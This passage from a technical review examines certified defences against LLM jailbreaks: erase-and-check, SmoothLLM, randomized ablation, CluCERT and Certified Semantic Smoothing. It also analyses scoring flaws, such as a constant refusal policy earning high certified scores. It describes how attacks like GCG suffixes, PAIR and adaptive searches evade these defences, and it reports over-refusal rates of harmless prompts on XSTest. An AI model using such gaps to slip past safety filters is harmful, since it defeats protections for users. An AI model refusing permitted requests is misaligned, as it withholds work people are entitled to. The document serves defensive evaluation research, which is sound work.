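The losses are small, at most two prompts out of 120, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened versions of harmless prompts as harmless. Llama 2 had no such training. Its accuracy on harmless prompts stayed above 97% for suffixes of up to 30 tokens, but fell faster when the attacker could insert a block anywhere. Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens because longer ones significantly worsened both accuracy and running time. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would probably have produced more refusals.

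The certificate covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would attack their own harmless prompt to get it refused. This is true of ordinary users, but an attacker who controls part of someone else's prompt could have a reason to do so. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the Llama 2 version would score 46% under the strict count at any radius from 1 to d, because no harmless prompt has a certificate. Reporting a separate figure for each group is clearer, since a filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100% on the harmful prompts.

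Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions for developers who don't need a proof. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with 20-token suffixes. It often worked without checking the exact original request, because the filter also flagged versions with a few extra or missing tokens. But it might miss a future attack that the full procedure would be certain to catch, so the 90% is an empirical result, like any attack success rate.

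### SmoothLLM's formula depends on the attack

Robey and colleagues also give what they call a certificate for SmoothLLM. It is a formula for the defence success probability (DSP), the chance that SmoothLLM returns a harmless response to a particular attacked prompt.

The formula depends on the assumption that the attack suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change and works whenever fewer than k change.

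Suppose an attacked prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix. For each copy, SmoothLLM picks M positions at random and puts a random character from an alphabet of v characters in each. The DSP follows in four steps, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

1. The chance that exactly i of the M positions fall in the suffix is C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) ÷ C(m, M).
2. A random character differs from the old one with probability (v − 1)/v, so a few of those i characters may stay the same.
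3. Adding up all the cases in which at least k suffix characters really change gives f, the chance that the attack fails on one copy.
4. SmoothLLM returns a harmless response if the attack fails on at least half of the n copies.

The last step is the same as getting at least n/2 heads from n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability f:

DSP = sum of C(n, t) × f^t × (1 − f)^(n − t), for every whole number t from n/2 to n

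Robey and colleagues' printed formula for f has C(M, i) where it should have C(s, i). This appears to be a slip, because the printed version would make f almost zero in realistic cases.

The attacked prompts they generated for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. This table gives the DSP for such a prompt if SmoothLLM makes ten copies and alters eight characters (5%) in each.

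| k | Chance that the attack fails on one copy | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.9% | almost 0% |

All three rows describe the same defence and differ only in the assumed fragility of the suffix. Altering 16 characters per copy would raise the DSP at k = 8 to about 99%, but would also make ordinary prompts harder to read. Even with 5% of characters altered, in one continuous stretch in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

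A developer can estimate k for attacks that already exist, but a future attacker may find a suffix that withstands more changes. Taken literally, the assumption that suffixes are k-unstable is also almost certainly false. If two suffixes of the same length both work on the same request and differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable, because changing one into the other changes at least k characters without stopping the jailbreak.

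The DSP also applies to a single submission, so an attacker can improve the odds by sending the same prompt again.

The DSP is therefore not a certified accuracy. A certified accuracy of 92% for erase-and-check means that 92% of the tested requests are safe from every suffix of up to d tokens, whereas a DSP of 92% means that a single attempt at an attack of an assumed kind has a 92% chance of failing. A developer who put both figures in a column headed "certified" would mislead readers about SmoothLLM.

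### Attacks that usually fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether jailbreaks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They used 500 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. GCG searches for a string of characters to add, while PAIR uses a language model to rephrase the request more persuasively. In both cases, success declined gradually as more characters changed. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted this curve for i randomly altered characters:

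attack success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376 × i) + 0.013

The curve never reaches zero, so they replaced the old assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if, among random copies in which at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak works with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero takes us back to an attack that always fails after k changes. The new lower bound for one copy is

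f ≥ (1 − ε) × chance that at least k of the altered positions fall in the suffix

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 5%, and the fitted curve drops below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters 24. At least six of the altered characters fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so f is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. To reach the organisation's target DSP of 95%, Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, which would give a DSP above 99.99%, although by their formula two would be enough.

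This is a better assumption, because a few working variants of a suffix no longer contradict it. But the definition applies to one suffix, while the 5% is an average over many attacks. Suppose nine attacks in ten never work after six changes and the tenth works half the time. The average is 5%, but the DSP against the tenth attack, which a sensible attacker would reuse, is only about 60% with ten copies.

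Judge error may also account for part of the success rate that remains on the curve after many changes. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often made the model reply that the question contained unrelated words, and that several judges counted this reply as a jailbreak.

The larger problem is that the curve describes attacks that were not designed to survive random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that developers would have to refit it for each model and attack, and they found PAIR harder to disrupt than GCG. Robey and colleagues tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a stronger version of GCG that searches against the whole defended system. It broke SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of 50 prompts, depending on the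 model. The paper's phrase-matching judge may have counted some garbled replies as successes, but these rates are still far above the less than 1% that Robey and colleagues reported for GCG.

### Randomized ablation

Randomized ablation assumes a limit on how many tokens the attacker replaces, but nothing about how fragile the attack is. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed it for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hiding all but a few pixels in each copy of the image. The same proof works for tokens, and Cheng and colleagues use it in their jailbreak defence, Certified Semantic Smoothing.

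Suppose a prompt has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker replaces r. (Here k counts the tokens that stay visible, not the changes that break an attack.) If a copy shows none of the replaced tokens, it looks the same before and after the attack, so its vote can't change. The share of copies like this is

ρ = C(N − r, k) ÷ C(N, k)

The attacker can influence only the remaining share, 1 − ρ. Let p be the share of the full vote for the winning label. In the worst case, every copy that the attacker can influence had voted for that label and now votes for the other one, so the label's share after the attack is at least p − (1 − ρ). With two labels, it still wins if this is more than 1/2, which gives the condition

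p > 1.5 − ρ

For the six-word request with two words showing, ρ is 10/15 and p must exceed 83.3%. That requires at least 13 of the 15 votes, which matches the direct count. This table applies the formula to a 50-token prompt when each copy shows five tokens.

| Tokens replaced | Share of copies unaffected (ρ) | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | above 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.808 | above 0.692 |
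| 3 | 0.724 | above 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.647 | above 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.577 | above 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.513 | above 0.987 |
| 7 | 0.454 | impossible |

A certificate for seven replacements would require more than 100% of the vote, so no classifier can get one at this setting. In practice, p is the lower confidence bound from a sample. With 100 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%, even a unanimous vote gives a bound of 0.933, which limits the radius to five replacements.

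Showing fewer tokens raises the maximum radius but gives the classifier less to read. To certify 20 replacements in a 50-token prompt, each copy could show only one token, and hardly any classifier can recognise a harmful request from a single token. If each copy shows half of the tokens or more, not even one replacement can be certified. Longer prompts don't help much. If each copy shows a tenth of the tokens, the maximum radius is six however long the prompt is.

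Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. With five pixels showing, their classifier got 32% of the pictures right. With 45 showing, it got 96.7% right, and the median certified radius was eight pixels. With 100 showing, accuracy rose to 98.75%, but the median radius fell to four.

Their certified accuracy is the strict count. They were equally strict when they attacked the classifier, counting an abstention as a success for the attacker. The median successful attack had to change 31 pixels, so the certificates understated how well the classifier resisted this particular attack.

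### Why the certificate must start from the original prompt

To show that a harmful request is safe from attack, a researcher has to certify the original request, so that the attacked versions fall within the certified radius.

Suppose a researcher instead takes a 30-token request with a 20-token suffix attached, runs randomized ablation on all 50 tokens, and gets a certified "refuse" label with a radius of five. This proves that the defence will still refuse if an attacker replaces up to five tokens of that prompt. But another suffix might differ in all 20 tokens, far outside the radius. Counting such results over a set of attacked prompts would therefore measure how the defence handles those attacks and close variants of them, but not every suffix.

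If the attack has already worked, a certificate around the attacked prompt proves that the attack will keep working after small changes to that prompt. A deployed system can't avoid this problem because it receives only the final prompt. Researchers can, because they have the original requests. Chen and colleagues start from the classifier's vote on the original prompt, then find the worst result an attacker could cause within a given distance of it.

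### Adding, replacing and rewording

Erase-and-check covers added text, while randomized ablation covers replaced tokens. This table shows whether each method covers four ways of attacking the request "How do I build a bomb".

| Change | Erase-and-check | Randomized ablation | SmoothLLM's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 20-token suffix | Yes, if d is at least 20 | No | Only if the suffix is fragile enough |
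| Insert one word at the start | Yes, if it erases blocks anywhere | No | No |
| Replace one word | No | Yes, if the radius is at least one | No |
| Retell the request as a story | No | No | No |

Erase-and-check gives no guarantee if an attacker writes "b0mb" instead of "bomb", because erasing tokens never brings back the original word. Randomized ablation has trouble with insertions instead, because it compares two prompts position by position. A word inserted at the start shifts every later word by one and may count as a change to every token.

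Running both defences does not guarantee protection against an attacker who replaces one word and also adds a suffix. Erase-and-check can remove the suffix but cannot restore the replaced word, and the suffix makes the prompt longer than the one that randomized ablation certified.

The guarantee also depends on the unit of change. SmoothLLM counts changed characters, whereas the other two methods count changed tokens. A single typed character can change how a model splits the surrounding text into tokens, and Chen and colleagues note that even an extra space can do this. Their attack's success rate fell from 88% to 9.3% when they stopped checking that it used the same tokens during its search and its final test. A certificate for one replaced token may therefore not cover one mistyped letter.

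### What CluCERT adds

Hiding most of a sentence can make it unreadable. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, so that the classifier votes on complete sentences. It keeps the two-sample structure described earlier and abstains when the top two labels are too close in the first sample.

Wang and colleagues also change the bound on how much an attacker can shift the winning label's share of the vote. In randomized ablation, this bound is 1 − ρ. They multiply it by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the replacements preserve the sentence's meaning. If γ is 1, the bound stays the same. If γ is 0.5, a 50-token prompt with five original tokens in each copy could get a certificate for seven replacements with 77.3% of the vote. The ordinary formula can't give this certificate at any vote share.

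A value of γ below 1 is valid only if it holds for every word the attacker might choose. A single word that switches all the affected copies would make γ equal to 1, so an average over typical replacements can't justify a certificate.

Filling the gaps could also invalidate the ablation proof, which relies on hidden words leaving no trace. CluCERT's formal definition fills each gap using only the visible words, which would preserve this property. But the method takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and from words with similar numerical representations. If it looks up synonyms of the hidden word, a copy that hides the attacker's word will still contain a synonym of it. The attacker could then influence every copy, not just those that show the attacker's word.

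CluCERT also groups the altered copies of a sentence by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. Wang and colleagues prove that this increases the certified radius if it shifts votes towards the leading label. But discarding copies gives the attacker more influence over the remaining votes. If one replaced word affects 10% of all copies and the largest group contains 40% of them, the affected copies could make up a quarter of the votes that count. Applying the original bound to the filtered votes would then overstate the radius.

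Finally, CluCERT uses a language model to shorten the input to its most important words, and computes the radius on this shortened version. But an attacker edits the full prompt, and replacing one word there could change which words the language model keeps, so that several words of the shortened version change. A radius of three on the shortened text therefore doesn't guarantee safety against three changes to the full prompt. Wang and colleagues say that shortening the input focuses the guarantee on the sentence's core meaning, but it also makes their radius hard to compare with one computed on the full prompt.

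### How much a better proof could help

Chen and colleagues use strong attacks to find an upper limit on a defence's robustness and certificates to find a lower one. Their attack reduced robustness to 0% for nearly all the deterministic defences they tested. It left robustness at 80% to 88% for two defences that hide or replace random tokens, but they do not take this as good evidence of safety, because randomness can keep the search from finding attacks that work.

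To calculate the lower limit, they look for the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote. They treat this as a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing items by weight and value:

1. Each possible altered copy is an item. Its weight is its probability when the prompt is the original, and its value is its probability when the prompt is the attacked version.
2. The worst classifier assigns its correct votes to copies that are common for the original prompt but rare for the attacked one.
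3. It continues until the weights add up to the observed share of correct votes. The total value is then the lowest share that could remain after the attack.

Suppose the defence hides each token independently with probability β, and the attacker replaces r tokens. A copy hides all r of them with probability β^r, so the calculation gives

share after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^r)

This is the ablation formula with β^r in place of ρ. At β = 0.9, the maximum radius is again six. Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound is "tight", meaning that no proof using only the classifier's share of the vote on the original prompt can give a better bound. A larger radius would require altering the prompt differently or having more information about the classifier.

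They show that replacing tokens with random ones gives a radius at least as large as hiding them, if the share of correct votes is the same. The share usually differs, because a classifier has more information when missing pixels are marked than when they are replaced with random ones it can't distinguish from real ones. This can explain why Levine and Feizi got a median radius of eight pixels on handwritten digits by hiding pixels, compared with four for a rival method that replaced them at random.

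With random replacement, a GPT-4o safety filter had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench. For suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues count the changes as token replacements within a padded region of the prompt, and a Llama 3 filter had an average radius of 6.41. Both radii are much smaller than the 20-token suffixes in their own attacks. An average also doesn't show how many prompts are certified at a given radius. If a filter certified half its prompts at a radius of four and the rest at zero, its average would be two, but its certified accuracy at radius one would be only 50%.

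Certifying much larger changes might not even be desirable. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding a suffix with instructions to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous. The complete prompt is then arguably harmless, so a certificate that the filter will still label it harmful would guarantee a wrong label.

### A certified label is not a certified answer

Except for SmoothLLM's conditional formula, these certificates cover the label a classifier gives to a prompt, not the response a language model writes. If a safety filter misses a harmful prompt, the model behind it may still refuse, so the filter's certified accuracy can understate the safety of the whole system.

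Chen and colleagues describe two ways to certify the model itself. The first is to prove that its response won't begin with "sure", because many automated attacks search for a prompt that produces this word. This would stop those attacks, but an attacker could aim for a different opening. The second is to run the model on many altered copies of the prompt, have a judge label each response, and certify that most of the responses are safe. They expect this to be difficult in practice and certify only safety filters in their main experiments. The certificate would also be only as reliable as the judge.

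## Can a useless defence still score well under the strict count?

A system that refuses every prompt has a certified accuracy of 100% at every radius if the test contains only harmful prompts. The strict count gives no credit for abstentions, wrong labels or uncertified answers, but this system produces none of them on such a test. Every altered copy of a prompt gets the vote "refuse", so the system never abstains. "Refuse" is the correct label for a harmful prompt, and no change to the prompt can alter the system's answer.

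Adding harmless prompts lowers the score, because "refuse" is the wrong label for them. On a test set that is half harmless, a system that refuses everything gets 50%. Its score always equals the share of harmful prompts in the test, while a system that answers everything gets a score equal to the share of harmless ones. This table compares both systems with the defence from the 1,000-prompt example, which scored 60% on harmful prompts and 50% on harmless ones.

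| Harmful prompts in the test | Refuse everything | Answer everything | Example defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 51% |

When it refuses undecided prompts, the example defence blocks 92% of harmful prompts and answers 68% of harmless ones, so it is far more useful than the other two systems. Yet it scores higher than both only if between about 45% and 56% of the test prompts are harmful. A larger radius would also lower its score but leave theirs unchanged.

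### One-sided tests in practice

Researchers sometimes compute certified scores on harmful prompts alone. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certified LLaVA 1.6, which takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. The researchers kept a harmful text prompt fixed, added random noise to the picture, and had a second language model label each reply "harmful" or "harmless". They reported certified accuracy and the average certified radius over a collection of harmful prompts. A model that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would have got the best possible result on both.

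The main aim was to find out how many noisy copies a certificate needs. With 100 copies, the average radius was roughly 60% of its value with 1,000 copies and about half of its value with 10,000. A model that refused everything would show almost the same pattern, with figures of 61% and 47% based on the ceilings on CERTIFY's radius given earlier. At least one prompt failed to certify because most of the replies were harmful, so LLaVA did not refuse everything. But the average doesn't show how much of the measured robustness comes from recognising harm, and including harmless prompts would have helped to show this.

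A developer might also build a nearly constant system by accident. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) smoothed image classifiers that had not been trained on noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, noise of σ = 0.5 reduced accuracy to 0% on more than three quarters of the classes, while accuracy on one class reached 98%. The smoothed classifier gave nearly every picture one of the same few labels.

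Something similar could happen to a jailbreak filter that classifies prompts by voting over copies with most of their words hidden. If the filter treats any unintelligible fragment as suspicious, its smoothed version will refuse almost everything, including harmless prompts. It will then look highly robust on a test with only harmful prompts.

### The constant-policy check

A constant policy gives the same output to every input. Before reading a table of results, readers can calculate what "refuse everything" and "answer everything" would have scored on the same test. They need only the scoring formula and the number of prompts of each kind, not new experiments. If a constant policy would come close to the top of the table, the score can't show that the leading defence distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

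Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this check to R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels each record of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The task has the same two-label structure as a jailbreak filter, though it involves no certificates. The version they used has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe":

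F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, because that is the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Therefore

F1 = 2 × π × 1 ÷ (π + 1) = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse, with scores between 0.30 and 0.57. The constant answer's score rises with the share of unsafe records. It would be 0.947 if 90% of the records were unsafe, and a perfect 1 if all of them were.

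F1 is easy to game in this way because it gives no direct credit for correctly recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy fixes this by averaging the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that the model labels correctly. A model that always answers "unsafe", or always answers "safe", gets 100% on one share and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever the mix of safe and unsafe records.

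Two of the real models had similar F1 scores but different balanced accuracies. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records, with an F1 of 0.702 and a balanced accuracy of 0.76. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, so it was close to a constant policy. Its published figures still imply an F1 of about 0.70, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52.

The 0.690 follows from arithmetic alone, but the number of models scoring below it depends on which models Wang and colleagues tested, and they ran each one only once. They also say that all five lower-scoring models could tell safe records from unsafe ones. That overstates the ability of Claude 3 Haiku, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and whose figures imply an F1 of about 0.57.

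An agent can also score as safe because it is incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm measures how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. For agents, the check should therefore include "do nothing" as well as "refuse everything".

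The result of the check does not prove that a defence is good or useless. The example defence fails on a test with 90% harmful prompts because it scores 59%, while refusing everything scores 90%. Papers should report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, as Kumar and colleagues do for erase-and-check.

### How the average certified radius rewards a constant answer

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrong predictions counted as zero. ACR seems to follow the same principle as the strict count, because an input raises the average only if it is correctly classified and certified.

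The two measures are closely related. Suppose a researcher plots certified accuracy against the radius. An input with a correct label and a certified radius of 2 raises the curve at every radius from 0 to 2, so it adds an area of 2 ÷ m, where m is the number of inputs. Adding up all the inputs gives

ACR = area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius

A classifier can therefore get a large ACR by certifying many inputs at small radii or a few inputs at large ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that gives every input the same label can reach any ACR, however large. Their proof has three steps:

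1. If there are K classes, the most common one contains at least 1/K of the test inputs. The constant classifier always answers with that class, so it labels at least this share correctly.
2. All N noisy copies of each input get the same label, so each correct prediction has a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
3. The ACR is therefore at least σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) ÷ K, which grows without limit as N increases.

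Exceeding a target M requires N to be larger than ln(α) ÷ ln(Φ(MK/σ)). The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem still holds.

A constant classifier's ACR can be made arbitrarily large with enough copies of each input, but it grows extremely slowly. With two equally common classes and α = 0.001, an ACR of 3σ would take about 7 billion copies per input. The number of classes matters more in practice. With the usual 100,000 copies, a constant classifier gets an ACR of about 0.38σ on a test with ten equal classes, lower than that of any real CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper. With two equal classes, it gets 1.91σ. A jailbreak filter that chooses between "refuse" and "answer" has only two classes, so it is the kind of classifier whose ACR is easiest to inflate.

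### A ranking that depends on the number of copies

Sun and colleagues compare two imaginary classifiers on a test with two classes of equal size. One gives every input the same label, so it is right half the time. The other labels 90% of each input's noisy copies correctly, so its majority vote is always right. This table shows their ACRs with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last row is calculated from the same formulas.

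| Copies per input | Always the same label | 90% of copies right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice between 50 and 200 copies, but few researchers would base an argument on a gap of 0.004. The last row is more serious because Sun and colleagues found that the constant classifier stays ahead at every sample size above 200, so measuring more carefully strengthens the wrong conclusion.

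Extra copies raise the maximum possible radius, but this helps much only when the vote is nearly unanimous, because a 90% share of the vote can never give a radius above 1.28σ.

The radius formula also rewards small improvements very unevenly. Raising an input's share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Sun and colleagues point out that this adds as much to the ACR as raising another input from 0% to 76%. In a jailbreak test, a filter would therefore gain as much from strengthening an already very secure refusal as from usually refusing a request it had always let through.

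### Reaching a record by neglecting hard inputs

Sun and colleagues then tested whether researchers could get a record ACR by concentrating on easy pictures. They started with the standard method of training a classifier on noisy pictures and made three changes:

1. Partway through training, they discarded every picture whose noisy copies got the right label less than 40% or 50% of the time, depending on the noise level.
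2. They showed the classifier the easiest remaining pictures more often.
3. They searched for noise that would fool the classifier on those pictures, so that it still had something to learn from them.

On CIFAR-10, they kept 91% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. This table gives their results at σ = 1.0. CAT-RS held the previous record.

| Training method | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
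|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Discarding hard pictures only | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The ACR rose by 58% over the standard method, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 9.5 percentage points. CAT-RS had shown nearly the same gain and loss. Discarding hard pictures alone did not set a record. The other two changes together gave an ACR of 0.818, just above CAT-RS, and adding the discarding step raised it to 0.844.

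The new method clearly sets a record only at this noise level. At σ = 0.25 its best result was 0.564, against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but its average over three training runs was 0.561. On ImageNet it didn't beat the best existing methods, although it achieved 85% to 97% of their improvement over standard training.

Some of the improvement was real. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard pictures raised certified accuracy at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and lowered accuracy at radius 0 only from 81.3% to 81.2%. At σ = 1.0, the record classifier withstands large changes on more pictures. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii. Under the definition used here, training for a high ACR is not metric hacking in itself, but it becomes so when researchers describe a gain at some radii and a loss at others as an overall improvement.

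Sun and colleagues found evidence that this is common. They surveyed papers on general-purpose smoothing methods at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024, and identified ten that modified the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight reported ACR, and seven of those had not improved certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues conclude that these seven based their claims on ACR alone, though this is an inference about the papers' reasoning. They also note that smoothing papers commonly publish the full curve, so careful readers could often have seen the trade-off.

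Large radii can matter more for security than small ones. If attackers add 20 tokens to a prompt, for example, a certificate for one replaced token is little help. This is a reason to choose the radius that matches the attack and report certified accuracy there, whereas ACR averages over all radii, so certificates at irrelevant radii can make up for failures at the relevant one.

### What should replace the average?

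For comparisons that use the same number of copies and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting each training method's best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each method and radius. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the combined curve, like the best ImageNet results at each radius, doesn't describe any single defence.

When the number of copies may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of the votes. For every p from 50% to 100%, researchers would use many noisy copies, such as 100,000, to estimate the share of test inputs on which at least a fraction p of the copies get the right label. One classifier would count as better than another only if its share was higher at every p.

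Readers could then work out the expected certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the model again. For example, Sun and colleagues worked it out for radius 0.5 with σ = 1.0, 100 copies and α = 0.01. Certifying an input at that radius requires about 81% of the vote. Their classifier reached that share on 31.6% of the pictures, so its expected certified accuracy was 31.6%.

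This is much more informative than ACR, but it often doesn't identify a single best classifier. At σ = 0.5, the classifier with the record ACR was the worst of those tested for vote shares below 75%. In the two-class example, the constant classifier has 100% of the vote on half the inputs and the other has 90% on all of them, so neither is better at every vote share.

Publishing the distribution also doesn't fix a test that contains only harmful prompts. A system that refuses everything gets 100% of the vote on every prompt in such a test, so no real defence can score higher at any p.

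### Would a curve for each class be enough?

Plotting certified accuracy against radius separately for harmful and harmless prompts would expose both problems. A system that refuses everything would score 100% on harmful prompts and 0% on harmless ones at every radius. A defence that gained accuracy at large radii by giving up on hard prompts would show lower accuracy at small radii. Researchers who want a single number could report the lower of the two accuracies at a stated radius, which would be zero for any system that gives every prompt the same answer.

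Results from image classifiers suggest that separate curves would reveal more than just constant policies. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different amounts of noise and recorded the accuracy of the best and worst classes.

| Noise σ | ACR | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
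| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

The classifier in the last row has a higher ACR than the one in the first row, although it is less accurate on its best class than the first-row classifier is on its worst. These accuracies are for unaltered images, but certified results can be just as uneven across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier had high certified error on cats and dogs and low certified error on cars and ships.

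"Harmful" is itself a broad class. Suppose a filter gives every request for bomb-making instructions a certified refusal and lets through every request for help with fraud. If the test has equal numbers of each, the filter's curve for harmful prompts would be flat at 50%, which readers could mistake for moderate protection against both. Reporting each category of harm separately would prevent this, but it requires a large test, because with 50 prompts in a category, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

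The curve also depends on the number of copies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. With 200 copies and σ = 0.25, one model's certified accuracy stayed at or above 60% up to radius 0.30, then dropped sharply near 0.46, which is about the largest radius that 200 copies can certify at this σ. Researchers should mark this limit on the graph, along with the number of copies and α.

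Another result in the same paper shows why readers need the curves for each class. On one set of traffic data, a model had 100% certified accuracy at both reported radii. Its median radius was about 1.83σ at all three noise levels, which is the radius given by a unanimous vote over 200 copies at α = 0.001. An excellent classifier could produce these numbers, but so could one that gave every input the same label, if all the test inputs had that label. Readers could tell which was the case from the mix of labels and the results for each class.

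Separate curves can still make a defence look better than it is if the harmless prompts are too easy. In their audit, Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these and o3-mini refused 30%, while the other models refused 15% or fewer. On XSTest's openly harmful prompts, every model refused between 83% and 100%. o3-mini had recognised 97% of the safe records in R-Judge, so a developer relying on that figure could have badly underestimated how often it would refuse harmless requests. Judging an agent's records is a different task from answering prompts, but the same risk applies to certified scores. A filter could get a nearly perfect curve on harmless recipe and travel questions but still refuse a question about how to kill a frozen process.

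## Do the results of the paper that named the problem hold up?

Cheng and colleagues' paper, which warns of "the Metric Hacking trap", also presents a defence, Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS). They tested it on Llama-3-8B with 70% of the user's tokens visible in each copy of the prompt. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report a certified accuracy of 89.4% and an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

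The attack success rates may well be right. The certified figures don't follow from the paper's proof, which allows no certificate for even one changed token at that setting. These checks apply to the paper's first version, dated 2 February 2026.

### How CSS works

CSS is a form of randomized ablation with two additions. First, it hides tokens only in the user's part of the prompt, so the system prompt and the chat template, which an attacker can't edit, stay visible in every copy. Second, it hides a token by stopping the model from attending to it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions.

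The second addition is extra training, called Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning. Models trained on complete text do badly when half of it is missing, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts with random tokens hidden. They trained on 80% of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions and kept the rest for testing.

CSS then handles each prompt as follows:

1. Draw 100,000 copies, each showing a random selection of the user's tokens.
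2. Have the model label each copy "refuse" or "answer".
3. Take the more common label and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, L, on its share of the full vote, with α = 0.001.
4. If L is 1/2 or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise, return the label and the largest radius that satisfies the certificate's condition.

The abstention rule is nearly the same as CERTIFY's, except that CSS picks the label and computes the bound from the same sample. This can double the chance of a false certificate to about 0.2%. Halving α would fix this. The paper also calls the certificate "deterministic", although it is computed from a random sample and holds only with high probability.

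The paper also uses the strict definition of certified accuracy, so both of its counting rules are reasonable. The problem is in step 5, because a strict count is reliable only if the certificates it counts are valid.

### The theorem and its proof disagree

As in the earlier account of randomized ablation, ρ is the share of copies that show none of the replaced tokens. An attacker can move at most 1 − ρ of the vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by twice that amount, so the label is safe if

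lead before the attack > 2 × (1 − ρ) = 2 − 2ρ

Cheng and colleagues derive exactly this condition. They then write that inserting the formula for ρ gives their theorem, but the theorem has a different condition:

lead before the attack > 1 − 2ρ

The requirement has dropped by 1, the largest lead a label can have. The algorithm that computes the radius uses the theorem's version. Later in the paper, one argument relies on the theorem's condition and the next on the proof's.

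The proof's version of the inequality is correct. Levine and Feizi, whose work the paper doesn't cite, had already published it for images. They require the winner's share minus (1 − ρ) to exceed the runner-up's share plus (1 − ρ), which is the same inequality rearranged.

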